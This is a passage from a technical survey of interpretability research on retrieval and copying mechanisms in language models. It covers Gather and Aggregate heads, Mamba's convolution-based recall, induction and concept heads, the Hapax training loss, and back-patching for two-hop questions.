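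Bick and colleagues call the head in layer 16 a Gather head and the head in layer 17 an Aggregate head. The Gather head collects information from the tokens of an option, such as "B. Access Point", into the line break at the end of that option. The Aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the right answer, and that line break supplies the answer's letter.

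The steady score on the knowledge tests is weak evidence that the two heads are specialised. Four of the six tests have four answer options and the other two have two, so guessing would score about 33% on average, and the pruned model's score had little room to fall. The full model gives better evidence. Disabling 20 heads chosen for their importance to associative recall lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but lowered its knowledge score only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

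The pruned model also makes a single head look more important than it is in the full model. On an associative-recall test with 20 pairs, the full model scored 85.6%. It scored 76% without the Gather head and 62% without the Aggregate head. Pruning had removed other heads that share this work or compensate when a head is missing (self-repair).

### The same heads in state-space models

Bick and colleagues repeated the search in two SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B (distilled from Llama-3.1-8B), and found Gather and Aggregate heads in both. To check the description, they restricted the Gather heads to tokens within each answer option and the Aggregate heads to the final token of each option. The pruned models kept their MMLU accuracy under these restrictions.

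The SSM heads were less precise. Their weights spread onto neighbouring tokens, so a Gather head mixed in text from outside its option and an Aggregate head focused less sharply on the right line break. The SSMs also needed more of these heads. The pruned Llama model reached 98% of its MMLU score with one Aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba four to reach 86%.

The researchers conclude that SSMs spread recall over many weak heads. They cite Llamba-8B, whose MMLU score fell only from 60.7% to 58.1% when they disabled 30 heads. The smaller Llamba-3B fits this pattern less well. It lost ten points when they disabled ten heads, compared with seven for a transformer of the same size, and hardly declined further as they disabled more.

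### Replacing one head with attention

To test whether weak Aggregate heads cause the poor retrieval, Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba-8B one layer at a time. They trained each SSM layer to imitate the matching layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using inputs from Llama itself, and then assembled the layers without further training. This model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put Llama's original attention back in different places:

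| Version of the model | MMLU accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| SSM layers only | 33% | 0% |
| With head 24 of layer 17 from Llama | 44% | 32% |
| With heads 24 and 27 of layer 17 from Llama | 50% | 50% |
| With all of layer 17 from Llama | 50% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 100% |

Replacing other layers mostly had little effect or lowered the score. This is a good control because it shows that adding attention does not help everywhere. Two heads account for the whole benefit of replacing layer 17, which is strong evidence that the SSM layer reproduced those heads badly.

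But half of the gap remained, and the SSM-only model was unusually handicapped because each of its layers had been trained on Llama's correct activations, never on inputs containing errors from earlier layers. The released Llamba-8B, whose developers also trained all the layers together, scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. Training the layers together therefore closed about 80% of the gap, more than restoring the two heads did. On MMLU, at least, the surrounding parts can largely compensate for the lack of attention. They do not seem to do so on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, where Llamba-8B scores 20.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scores 90.8%, although differences in training may contribute to that gap.

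Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, gave a later set of models the chance to adapt. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much disabling each one hurt associative recall. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with SSM heads, and trained the whole network to imitate the original. The table gives average scores as percentages of the original model's:

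| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tests | Retrieval-heavy tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101.4 | 49.2 |
| Top 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 |
| Top 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 |
| Top 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 |
| 64, in layers 1 and 13 | 99.0 | 81.0 |
| 128, in layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 | 101.7 | 89.3 |
| All 512 | 103.0 | 98.2 |

Ten well-chosen heads did better than 128 heads in badly chosen layers, but slightly worse than other placements of 128 heads, so the ranking mainly reduces the number of attention heads needed. Results were similar for a model made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose score rose from 52.1% with no attention to 96.4% with ten heads.

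These experiments support the claim that most of the retrieval deficit lies in a few heads, at least in models of this kind. The rest of each network came from a transformer, so its MLP layers had already learned to work with those heads. A Mamba model trained from scratch might use them less effectively. The SSM heads still contribute to retrieval. With 20 attention heads kept, reducing the SSM's state to an eighth of its size lowered the score on the retrieval-heavy tests from 95.8% to 90.0%, and halving it again lowered the score to 81.0%.

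Models that combine attention and SSM layers from the start of training also rely on their attention for retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, ablated the attention in three such hybrids, and retrieval fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that steering worked mainly through attention in two hybrids, and *HydraHead* (2026) used patching to find a small set of heads that carries almost all of the signal for retrieval over long texts. However, the SSM layers in these hybrids were trained alongside attention, so their failure after an ablation doesn't show what they could have learned without attention.

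### Short convolutions in Mamba

Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven designs on associative recall, using lists of 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. To find out how each design solved the task, they replaced the key in the list so that the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activation at one position, just before the second layer.

If restoring the activation at the value (the "3" after "C") brings the answer back, the first layer has already associated the value with its key, and the second layer retrieves it. This is induction as transformers do it. If restoring the activation at the final "C" brings the answer back, the first layer has done the whole job. The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models of five designs:

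| Design | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The other two designs, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10%. Based, which alternates short convolutions with simplified attention, works like a transformer. Mamba gets most answers right but does so within one layer.

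Within that layer, Mamba's convolution normally spans four tokens. Models trained with a convolution of two or more tokens learned the task, but those with a convolution of one token or none at all failed. Restoring only the convolution's output showed that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution copied the key's identity to the position of the next key. In the example, the position of "F" would then hold information about both "C" and "3", and the SSM could retrieve the answer from there.

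Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, using the convolution in place of the previous-token head and the SSM in place of the induction head. An investigator who looked for the association only at the value, where transformers store it, would have missed it in nine of these ten models.

Not every kind of recall requires the convolution. The researchers also designed Associative Treecall, in which a grammar generates the text and related tokens can be any distance apart. An English equivalent is reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then completing "The chicken was eaten by". Without convolutions, Mamba assigned the right answer an average probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based did with its convolutions. Restoring the activation at the value now recovered most of the performance, so Mamba had learned the same two-layer method as a transformer, using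 only SSMs. Guessing was easier in this task because the vocabulary had only 20 symbols and the grammar made some pairings more likely than others. Still, the result shows that Mamba's SSM can associate keys with values when training leads it to do so.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bick and colleagues find the same mechanism in transformers and state-space models (SSMs), while Arora and colleagues find that most SSMs work differently from transformers. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models studied. Their own were large and pretrained on natural text, while those of Arora and colleagues had at most three layers and were trained only on artificial tasks.

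The distance between related tokens may also matter. In associative recall, each value comes right after its key, so a four-token convolution can connect them. In MMLU, an answer's letter and the line break after the answer can be too many tokens apart for one short convolution to connect. Arora and colleagues suggest that Mamba's ability to learn two-layer induction may explain the heads in large models. But their Mamba models with convolutions kept the one-layer method even on Associative Treecall, so distance alone can't explain the difference.

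Of the two SSMs in the study of large models, Falcon-Mamba is the better evidence that an SSM can develop Gather and Aggregate heads by itself, because it was not distilled from Llama. Llamba learned by imitating a transformer, and its Gather and Aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, so it may have inherited the mechanism.

### Recall and the learning rate

A design can also fail because its training went badly. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did over 3,000 training runs on copying and on a version of associative recall with several questions per list. Two-layer transformers learned to recall at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly at a few that an earlier study's coarser search could miss.

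The shape of the model also mattered. On the copying task, the results were:

| Design | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The wider Mamba copied perfectly even though, like the 24-layer Mamba, it had no attention. Greater width gives Mamba a larger state, so the result fits the theory that a small state limits copying. A researcher who compared the transformer only with the 24-layer Mamba, which has a similar number of parameters, might have blamed the lack of attention instead.

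DeltaNet, another recurrent design without attention, was about as stable as a transformer across learning rates. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba is hard to train because it shrinks its state at every step, which weakens the training signal from distant tokens. They argue that transformers and SSMs differ more in how easily they learn than in what they can express. That may be true of these short artificial tasks, but better training can't remove the limit of a fixed-size state on long texts. It is hard to tell whether the 8-billion-parameter Mamba models failed the phone-book test because of poor training or because of their fixed-size state, since a fine search over learning rates takes a lot of compute at that size.

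Okpekpe and Orvieto also exchanged parts between one-layer models:

| One-layer model | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2% | 99% |
| Mamba | 98% | 99% |

Adding a convolution to the attention model raises its accuracy by 97 points, while adding one to Mamba raises it by 1. The interaction between the convolution and the Mamba design is $99 - 99 - 98 + 2 = -96$ points, because either one alone brings accuracy to at least 98%. Most of Mamba's advantage over one-layer attention seems to come from the SSM, since an SSM followed by an MLP, arranged like a transformer layer, also reached 98%.

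Mamba's success without a convolution conflicts with Arora and colleagues' finding that it fails at associative recall when the convolution is removed. They also tried a range of learning rates, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. Their task had one question per list instead of several, so each example gave the model less to learn from. Training models on both versions of the task, with the same code and model sizes, would show whether this caused the different results.

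### When the convolution causes the failure

The convolution can also hurt performance. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, gave small models several sequences of three numbers, followed by one of them in reverse. The models had to identify which sequence had been reversed. Mamba learned its training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones, while a transformer did well on both.

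The SSM in Mamba never receives the separate tokens, only the convolution's blend of them. If the convolution has the weights $c_1$ to $c_4$, four tokens $v_1$ to $v_4$ and their reversal become

$$f = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + c_3 v_3 + c_4 v_4, \qquad g = c_1 v_4 + c_2 v_3 + c_3 v_2 + c_4 v_1.$$

These vectors usually differ, so the SSM has to match two blends that may have little in common. Mamba solved the task when Chen and colleagues let the original tokens bypass the convolution and added positional information. Someone who knew only that the transformer succeeded and Mamba failed would probably have blamed Mamba's lack of attention.

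That repair changed two things at once, and position information had helped Mamba in another of the researchers' experiments, so the convolution may not be the only cause. But a second task gave further evidence that it contributes. The models had to infer that a pair of symbols has the same effect in either order. Mamba favoured this symmetrical solution once the researchers made all the convolution's weights equal, and a transformer struggled to learn it once they added a convolution before its attention.

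### Better copying with fewer induction heads

A transformer can also copy badly although it has attention and induction heads. This was true of the ordinary transformers that Godey and Artzi compared with their copy-paste models, which copied better with fewer induction heads. At each step, the extra output part of a copy-paste model scores the earlier positions in the text, much as an attention head does. It adds up the scores of positions that hold the same token, which gives a distribution $p_{\text{copy}}$ over tokens to copy. The model mixes this with the ordinary prediction:

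$$p = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{vocab}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}.$$

The model learns when to make $\lambda$ large, without any labels that tell it when to copy.

On random sequences that repeated after 1,024 tokens, the ordinary transformer with full attention had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have had by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The repeat was within the length of text the model had trained on, and its attention could reach the right token, but the model still failed to predict it.

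Godey and Artzi tested their explanation, that the output layer is too narrow for the vocabulary, by also training models that read single bytes and have a vocabulary of only 257 entries. The output layer in these models is wider than the vocabulary, and the copying part did not improve them, as the explanation predicts.

In other models, the copying part seems to supply something that attention lacks. Each model had to find a seven-digit number hidden in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. Adding the copying part to a model whose attention reached back only 256 tokens raised its success rate from 14.3% to 99.4%. In a model with full attention, it raised the rate only from 49.7% to 54.8%. Limited access to earlier tokens was therefore probably the main fault in the first model, but not in the second.

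### Exchanging one part at a time

A transformer and a Mamba model differ in their attention, convolution, gate and MLP layers, and often in their best learning rate, so a direct comparison makes it hard to tell which difference matters. Exchanging a single part removes most of this confusion, but the result still depends on whether the researcher retrains the model. Bick and colleagues inserted Llama's heads without retraining, which tested whether the existing network could use them, whereas Okpekpe and Orvieto trained each variant from scratch to see whether that design could learn the task at all.

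Replacing an SSM head with an attention head also lets the model focus sharply on one token and gives it a memory that grows with the text, because attention keeps a record of every token. To find out which change a Mamba model needs to pass the phone-book test, a researcher could train one version with a few attention heads and another with a larger state that uses the same amount of memory. If only the version with attention passed, the amount of memory alone could not explain the original model's failure.

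## Comparing training runs: seeds, blocked components and induction heads

Suppose a Mamba model with added attention heads passes the phone-book test and one with a larger state fails. The difference may be due to the heads, or it may be due to chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data, and models that differ only in their seed can end up with different capabilities.

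### Identical designs with different results

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, and larger models were more often in the high-accuracy group. Models with one layer always failed on the longer numbers, however wide they were. The design therefore explains why a one-layer model fails, but not why a particular three-layer model does, because other three-layer models succeeded.

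An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, which might have turned small differences into two groups. But the groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst digit of each answer instead.

To test a larger model without training it from scratch many times, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model from 2024, and gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights. They then trained 80 versions on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group scored near 0% on MMLU because it didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions in the mix, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. Seeds of the same model can therefore differ in whether they answer in the required format, the problem that accounted for most of Mamba's poor MMLU score.

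*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the prompt lists the digits from 1 to 9, then repeats them up to 8. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to answer 9, but some of the smaller models never did.

The runs that succeeded did so abruptly. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining work once its heads attended to the right tokens. However, both checkpoints came from the same run, so an investigator would still have to check whether the failed runs lack these attention patterns.

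### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that every run of one design succeeds and every run of another fails, with $n$ runs of each. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce such a split if the design made no difference. The $n$ successes could then fall anywhere among the $2n$ runs with equal probability, and only two of the possible arrangements separate the designs completely. The probability is therefore

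$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

A related calculation gives the highest success rate that the failing design could plausibly have. If its true rate is $q$, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The last column of the table gives the value of $q$ for which this probability is 5%.

| Runs of each design | $p$ for a complete split | Success rate that $n$ failures leave plausible |
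|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | up to 95% |
| 3 | 0.10 | up to 63% |
| 4 | 0.029 | up to 53% |
| 5 | 0.008 | up to 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | up to 26% |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, a comparison needs at least four runs of each design, and four are enough only if every run of the stronger design succeeds and every run of the weaker one fails. If one run of the weaker design succeeds, $p$ rises to 0.14 with four runs each and 0.048 with five. Five failures in five runs are also weak evidence that a design can't learn the task, since it might still succeed almost half the time.

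The phone-book comparison at 8 billion parameters involved one transformer and two Mamba-family models. If success were unrelated to architecture and exactly one of the three models succeeded, it would be the transformer a third of the time. The claim that the fixed-size state causes the failure therefore depends on the other evidence, including the theory of copying and how errors grew with the length of the phone book.

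Running more seeds does not correct a bad choice of settings. Mamba learned associative recall at only a few of the learning rates that Okpekpe and Orvieto tried. Five runs at a poor learning rate could therefore all fail and give a $p$ of 0.008 against a transformer, even though Mamba can learn the task. Each design needs its own search for good settings before the seed comparison.

### Holding parts at their ideal values

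A failed seed doesn't show which part of a mechanism was slow to form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by controlling a network's activations throughout training. Their transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each prompt contained two labeled images and then repeated one of them, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0. The labels changed at random between prompts, so the network had to use the ones in the current prompt. For a long time it did no better than chance at choosing between the two labels. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

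A long delay followed by sudden progress can occur when several parts are useful only together. In a simplified version of the researchers' explanation, training has to find three numbers whose product is 1, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

Training then changes $a$ at a speed proportional to $bc\,(1 - abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01, because $a$ hardly affects the product while $b$ and $c$ are small. If a researcher instead holds $b$ and $c$ at 1 from the start, it is 0.9, and $a$ rises smoothly without a delay.

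Singh and colleagues call this method clamping. In the transformer, for example, they fixed one second-layer head's attention on the correct label, so the network only had to learn to turn that label into an answer. They concluded that three processes interact: the first layer passes on the previous token, then the induction head matches and copies. Matching and copying each improved fairly smoothly when they clamped everything else.

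Clamping can also identify which process is causing a delay. Training on more image classes delayed induction heads, and the clamped runs showed that matching had become harder to learn while copying had not. Training on more labels also delayed the heads, but by making copying harder rather than matching. If the researchers had stopped training before the heads formed, both networks would have lacked them for different reasons.

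Checkpoints of an ordinary run provide less clear evidence. When Singh and colleagues corrected the attention pattern in each saved checkpoint, copying still seemed to appear suddenly, because it had developed in a network that could not yet match. When they instead kept the attention pattern correct from the start of training, copying improved smoothly.

Supplying a component can have side effects. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying. A researcher who had tried only the eight-head version might have concluded that attention to the previous token was harmful.

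In the same study, the researchers also trained the network eight times, each time with all but one of its eight second-layer heads blocked throughout training. Every version eventually performed the training task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full network, so any of the eight heads could have learned the task without the other seven. When the researchers instead ablated seven heads in the full network, the remaining head's performance depended on how strong an induction head it had become, and the best reached 98%. The ablations showed how the full network had come to divide the work among its heads.

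### The 2022 evidence on in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text, such as worked examples in a prompt, to improve its later predictions. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They suggested that these heads also complete patterns with tokens that are similar, rather than identical, to the earlier ones.

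"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) in a short period between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form these heads, hardly improved at in-context learning.

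One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head has its own learned number $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. In the phone-book example, the key at "609" now includes information about "Powell", so one head can find the number without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

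This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed something and observed the predicted result. But the blended keys give every head access to the previous token, and mechanisms other than induction could use that information too. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence, including the ablations of trained heads, as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
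|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also named a possible common cause. The sudden change might happen when a model learns to use its layers in sequence, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The heads and the wider ability would then appear together even if neither produced the other.

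### Training without pressure to copy

A direct test is to train a language model that has little reason to form induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen. In "Powell 609 Quinn 415 Powell 609", the second "609" doesn't count. If $U$ is the set of tokens that remain, the loss is

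$$L_{\text{Hapax}} = -\frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The researchers trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. The Hapax model's loss ignored 31.7% of those tokens. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. As a control, the researchers trained a third model whose loss ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model's repetition accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The drop in copying was therefore caused by which tokens the loss ignored rather than how many.

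They also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. All the tests gave five examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent on a selection of tasks:

| Task | Ordinary 1B | Hapax 1B | Ordinary 2.8B | Hapax 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 42.0 |
| Pick out a person's name | 72.0 | 19.9 | 58.3 | 12.1 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 61.4 |
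| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 71.2 | 82.9 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 61.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment, right label absent from examples | 2.7 | 36.8 | 20.6 | 86.7 |

Accuracy fell most on tasks whose answer is in the question. At 2.8 billion parameters, the Hapax model did worse than the ordinary model on all 28 of them. Accuracy held up or improved on tasks that call for a new word, such as capitals and plurals. Across 34 tasks that don't require copying from the question, the ordinary 1B model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax 1B model 19.5%. At 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model averaged 23.0% and the Hapax model 25.2%.

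Sentiment is an exception among these 34 tasks because the examples usually include the right label, "positive" or "negative". A model can often succeed by copying a label, so Şahin and colleagues also tested the models with the right label removed from the examples. The ordinary models then did very badly, and the Hapax models did better than before. On average over the 34 tasks, removing the right answer from the examples put the Hapax model ahead by 22.1% to 15.1% at 1B and by 30.3% to 18.4% at 2.8B.

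This second comparison probably makes the Hapax models look better than they are. If the right answer is "positive" and no example contains it, all five examples are labelled "negative". A model that tends to avoid words already in the text would often answer "positive" whatever the review said. The larger Hapax model scored 86.7% here and 28.8% on the ordinary version, which suggests that it has this tendency. Capitals and plurals are better evidence, because their answers seldom appear in the examples and removing those that do hardly changed the scores.

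### What the older measure was measuring

The Hapax results also change the meaning of the 2022 timing evidence. Şahin and colleagues tracked the same difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This measure rose suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in the Hapax model, although the two models did about equally well on the 34 tasks. When they measured it only on tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared and the models did not reliably differ.

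Nearly a third of the training tokens complete an earlier pair, so better copying substantially lowers the average loss. Olsson and colleagues may therefore be right that induction heads produce most of in-context learning as they measured it. Their result doesn't extend to learning a new task from a few examples, such as giving plurals, where other heads seem to matter more. The Hapax models still developed function-vector heads, whose output represents the task to perform, and ablations showed that the models depended on these heads more than on those with the highest induction scores.

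The looser kind of induction is harder to rule out. In a stricter version of Hapax, the loss also ignored pairs that resembled an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of tokens. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, about half that of the ordinary model, as expected if loose matching were important. But translation improved from 4.3% to 7.9%, and the drop in average accuracy could also come from losing more than half of the training signal. The random control can't test this because it removed only as many tokens as the standard version did.

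The significance tests in the study compare two trained models on many questions, so they don't measure how much either model would vary with its seed. Şahin and colleagues also trained two more pairs of 1B models with other seeds. In the three ordinary models, 12, 8 and 9 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%, compared with 1, 1 and 2 in the Hapax models. The suppression of induction heads is therefore fairly certain. The differences on individual tasks are less certain, especially at 2.8B, where five runs of each kind would take about 13,400 A100 GPU-hours.

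### Two kinds of induction head

Part of the dispute comes from the term "induction head". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. To find the second kind, Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for heads that promote the token after next. For example, a tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" is the next token, a head that copies the whole word already promotes "ax", but a head that copies single tokens would not be expected to.

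In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token heads ruined the copying of random tokens but largely spared translation. Ablating the second kind, which the researchers call concept heads, made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying random tokens. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head can do this. Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

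Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, in which brain damage leaves patients able to reach a word's meaning but not its sound or spelling. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". Similarly, language models without their token heads paraphrased a text when asked to copy it.

To test what the concept heads carry, the researchers took the heads' outputs from a prompt translating a Spanish word into Italian and patched them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then often gave the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the language and kept the word.

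The distinction between token and concept heads helps explain the Hapax results. Suppressing exact copying left the 1B model with few strong token heads, but its concept heads developed about as well as the ordinary model's. A test on repeated random tokens finds only token heads, so if it finds none in a target model, "no induction heads" would be a poor explanation for that model's failure at translation.

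Concept heads might still need token heads at an earlier stage of training. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads started out as token heads and changed during training. The Hapax models developed concept heads without many strong token heads, which suggests that this stage isn't necessary. But the Hapax models follow Pythia's design, and Feucht and colleagues saw the change less clearly in Pythia, so training an OLMo model with the Hapax loss would be a better test.

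### What blocking adds to ablation, and what else it changes

Ablation shows how much a finished network depends on a part, while blocking the part during training shows whether the network needed it to acquire the ability, and the two results can differ. When Şahin and colleagues ablated the two strongest previous-token heads in the ordinary 1B model, its accuracy fell almost to zero. The same kind of ablation reduced accuracy less in the Hapax model, which has the same design but was trained differently and depends much less on these heads. A researcher who had only the ordinary model might have concluded that few-shot tasks require them.

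Blocking a part is also harder than removing it, because the model can learn another way to do the same job during training. In earlier attempts, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for the attention pattern of induction heads. The heads then attended one position away from the usual one, and the model could still copy. Resetting every head whose induction score passed 0.3 made a smaller model form three times as many induction heads as it otherwise would have. If either model had done well on few-shot tasks, that would have been no evidence about whether those tasks need copying.

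The Hapax loss avoids this problem by removing the incentive to copy, but it also changes other things. It leaves out a non-random sample of tokens that includes repeated names and set phrases, so the model gets less practice at predicting these by any method. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the Hapax model lowered the score of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The model may therefore fail at sentiment because it lacks heads that copy, because other heads suppress repetition, or both.

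Ablating the suppressing heads in the Hapax model would help separate these explanations. If the model's sentiment score recovered on ordinary prompts, suppression would account for at least part of the failure. If not, the researchers could clamp a few heads to the attention pattern of induction heads and briefly train only those heads' output weights with the normal loss. A quick recovery would suggest that the rest of the network could already use copied labels and had lacked only the heads to supply them.

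## Two failures with rival explanations: two-hop questions and long multiplication

Researchers have agreed about experimental results but disagreed about why models fail at two tasks: combining two known facts and multiplying long numbers. In both cases, some interventions repair the model, but the repairs fit more than one explanation.

### Combining two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon, whom the question never names, the bridge entity.

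Models often recall both facts needed for a two-hop question but fail to combine them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of 20 such questions on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 to 14 of the questions correctly, depending on the wording. They often gave the intermediate answer instead, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

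The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows each fact separately. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured this gap on four tasks. It fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 18% for o4-mini, a 2025 model that reasons in text before answering. The dispute is about models that respond immediately, without writing down the intermediate answer.

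### A second step that comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six models from the Llama and Pythia families. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as saying "Yoko Ono" in response to "The spouse of Imagine is". They studied failures only on questions where the model knew both facts it required.

The researchers used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt, which gets the model to describe the entity the state represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted Lennon as present. At the word "Imagine", they found the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in early layers. The final answer tended to appear in later layers, at the last word of the question.

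Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify the bridge, middle layers carry it to the end of the question, and later layers look up the second fact. The lookup could fail if the later layers don't store that fact. For example, if a model identifies Lennon at layer 12 but only layer 10 can supply his spouse's name, the model has the knowledge but can't use it, because layer 10 has already run.

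Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching, copying the hidden state at one word from a later layer to an earlier one. The model then has more layers left to finish the task, including some that the state had already passed. The table shows the percentage of failures that this rescued:

| Model | Failures tested | Patched at the end of the subject ("Imagine") | Patched at the last word |
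|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

These figures are upper limits because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so by luck, 39% of failures would count as rescued. Neighbouring pairs give similar results, so luck probably accounts for much less. Inserting states from unrelated questions would show how many rescues are due to luck.

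In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) fixed the layers for back-patching in advance. They always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B and trained a classifier to decide which words to patch. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% when the model reasoned in text. The net gain equals about 6% of the questions the model originally got wrong. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues also included questions where the model may not have known the facts.

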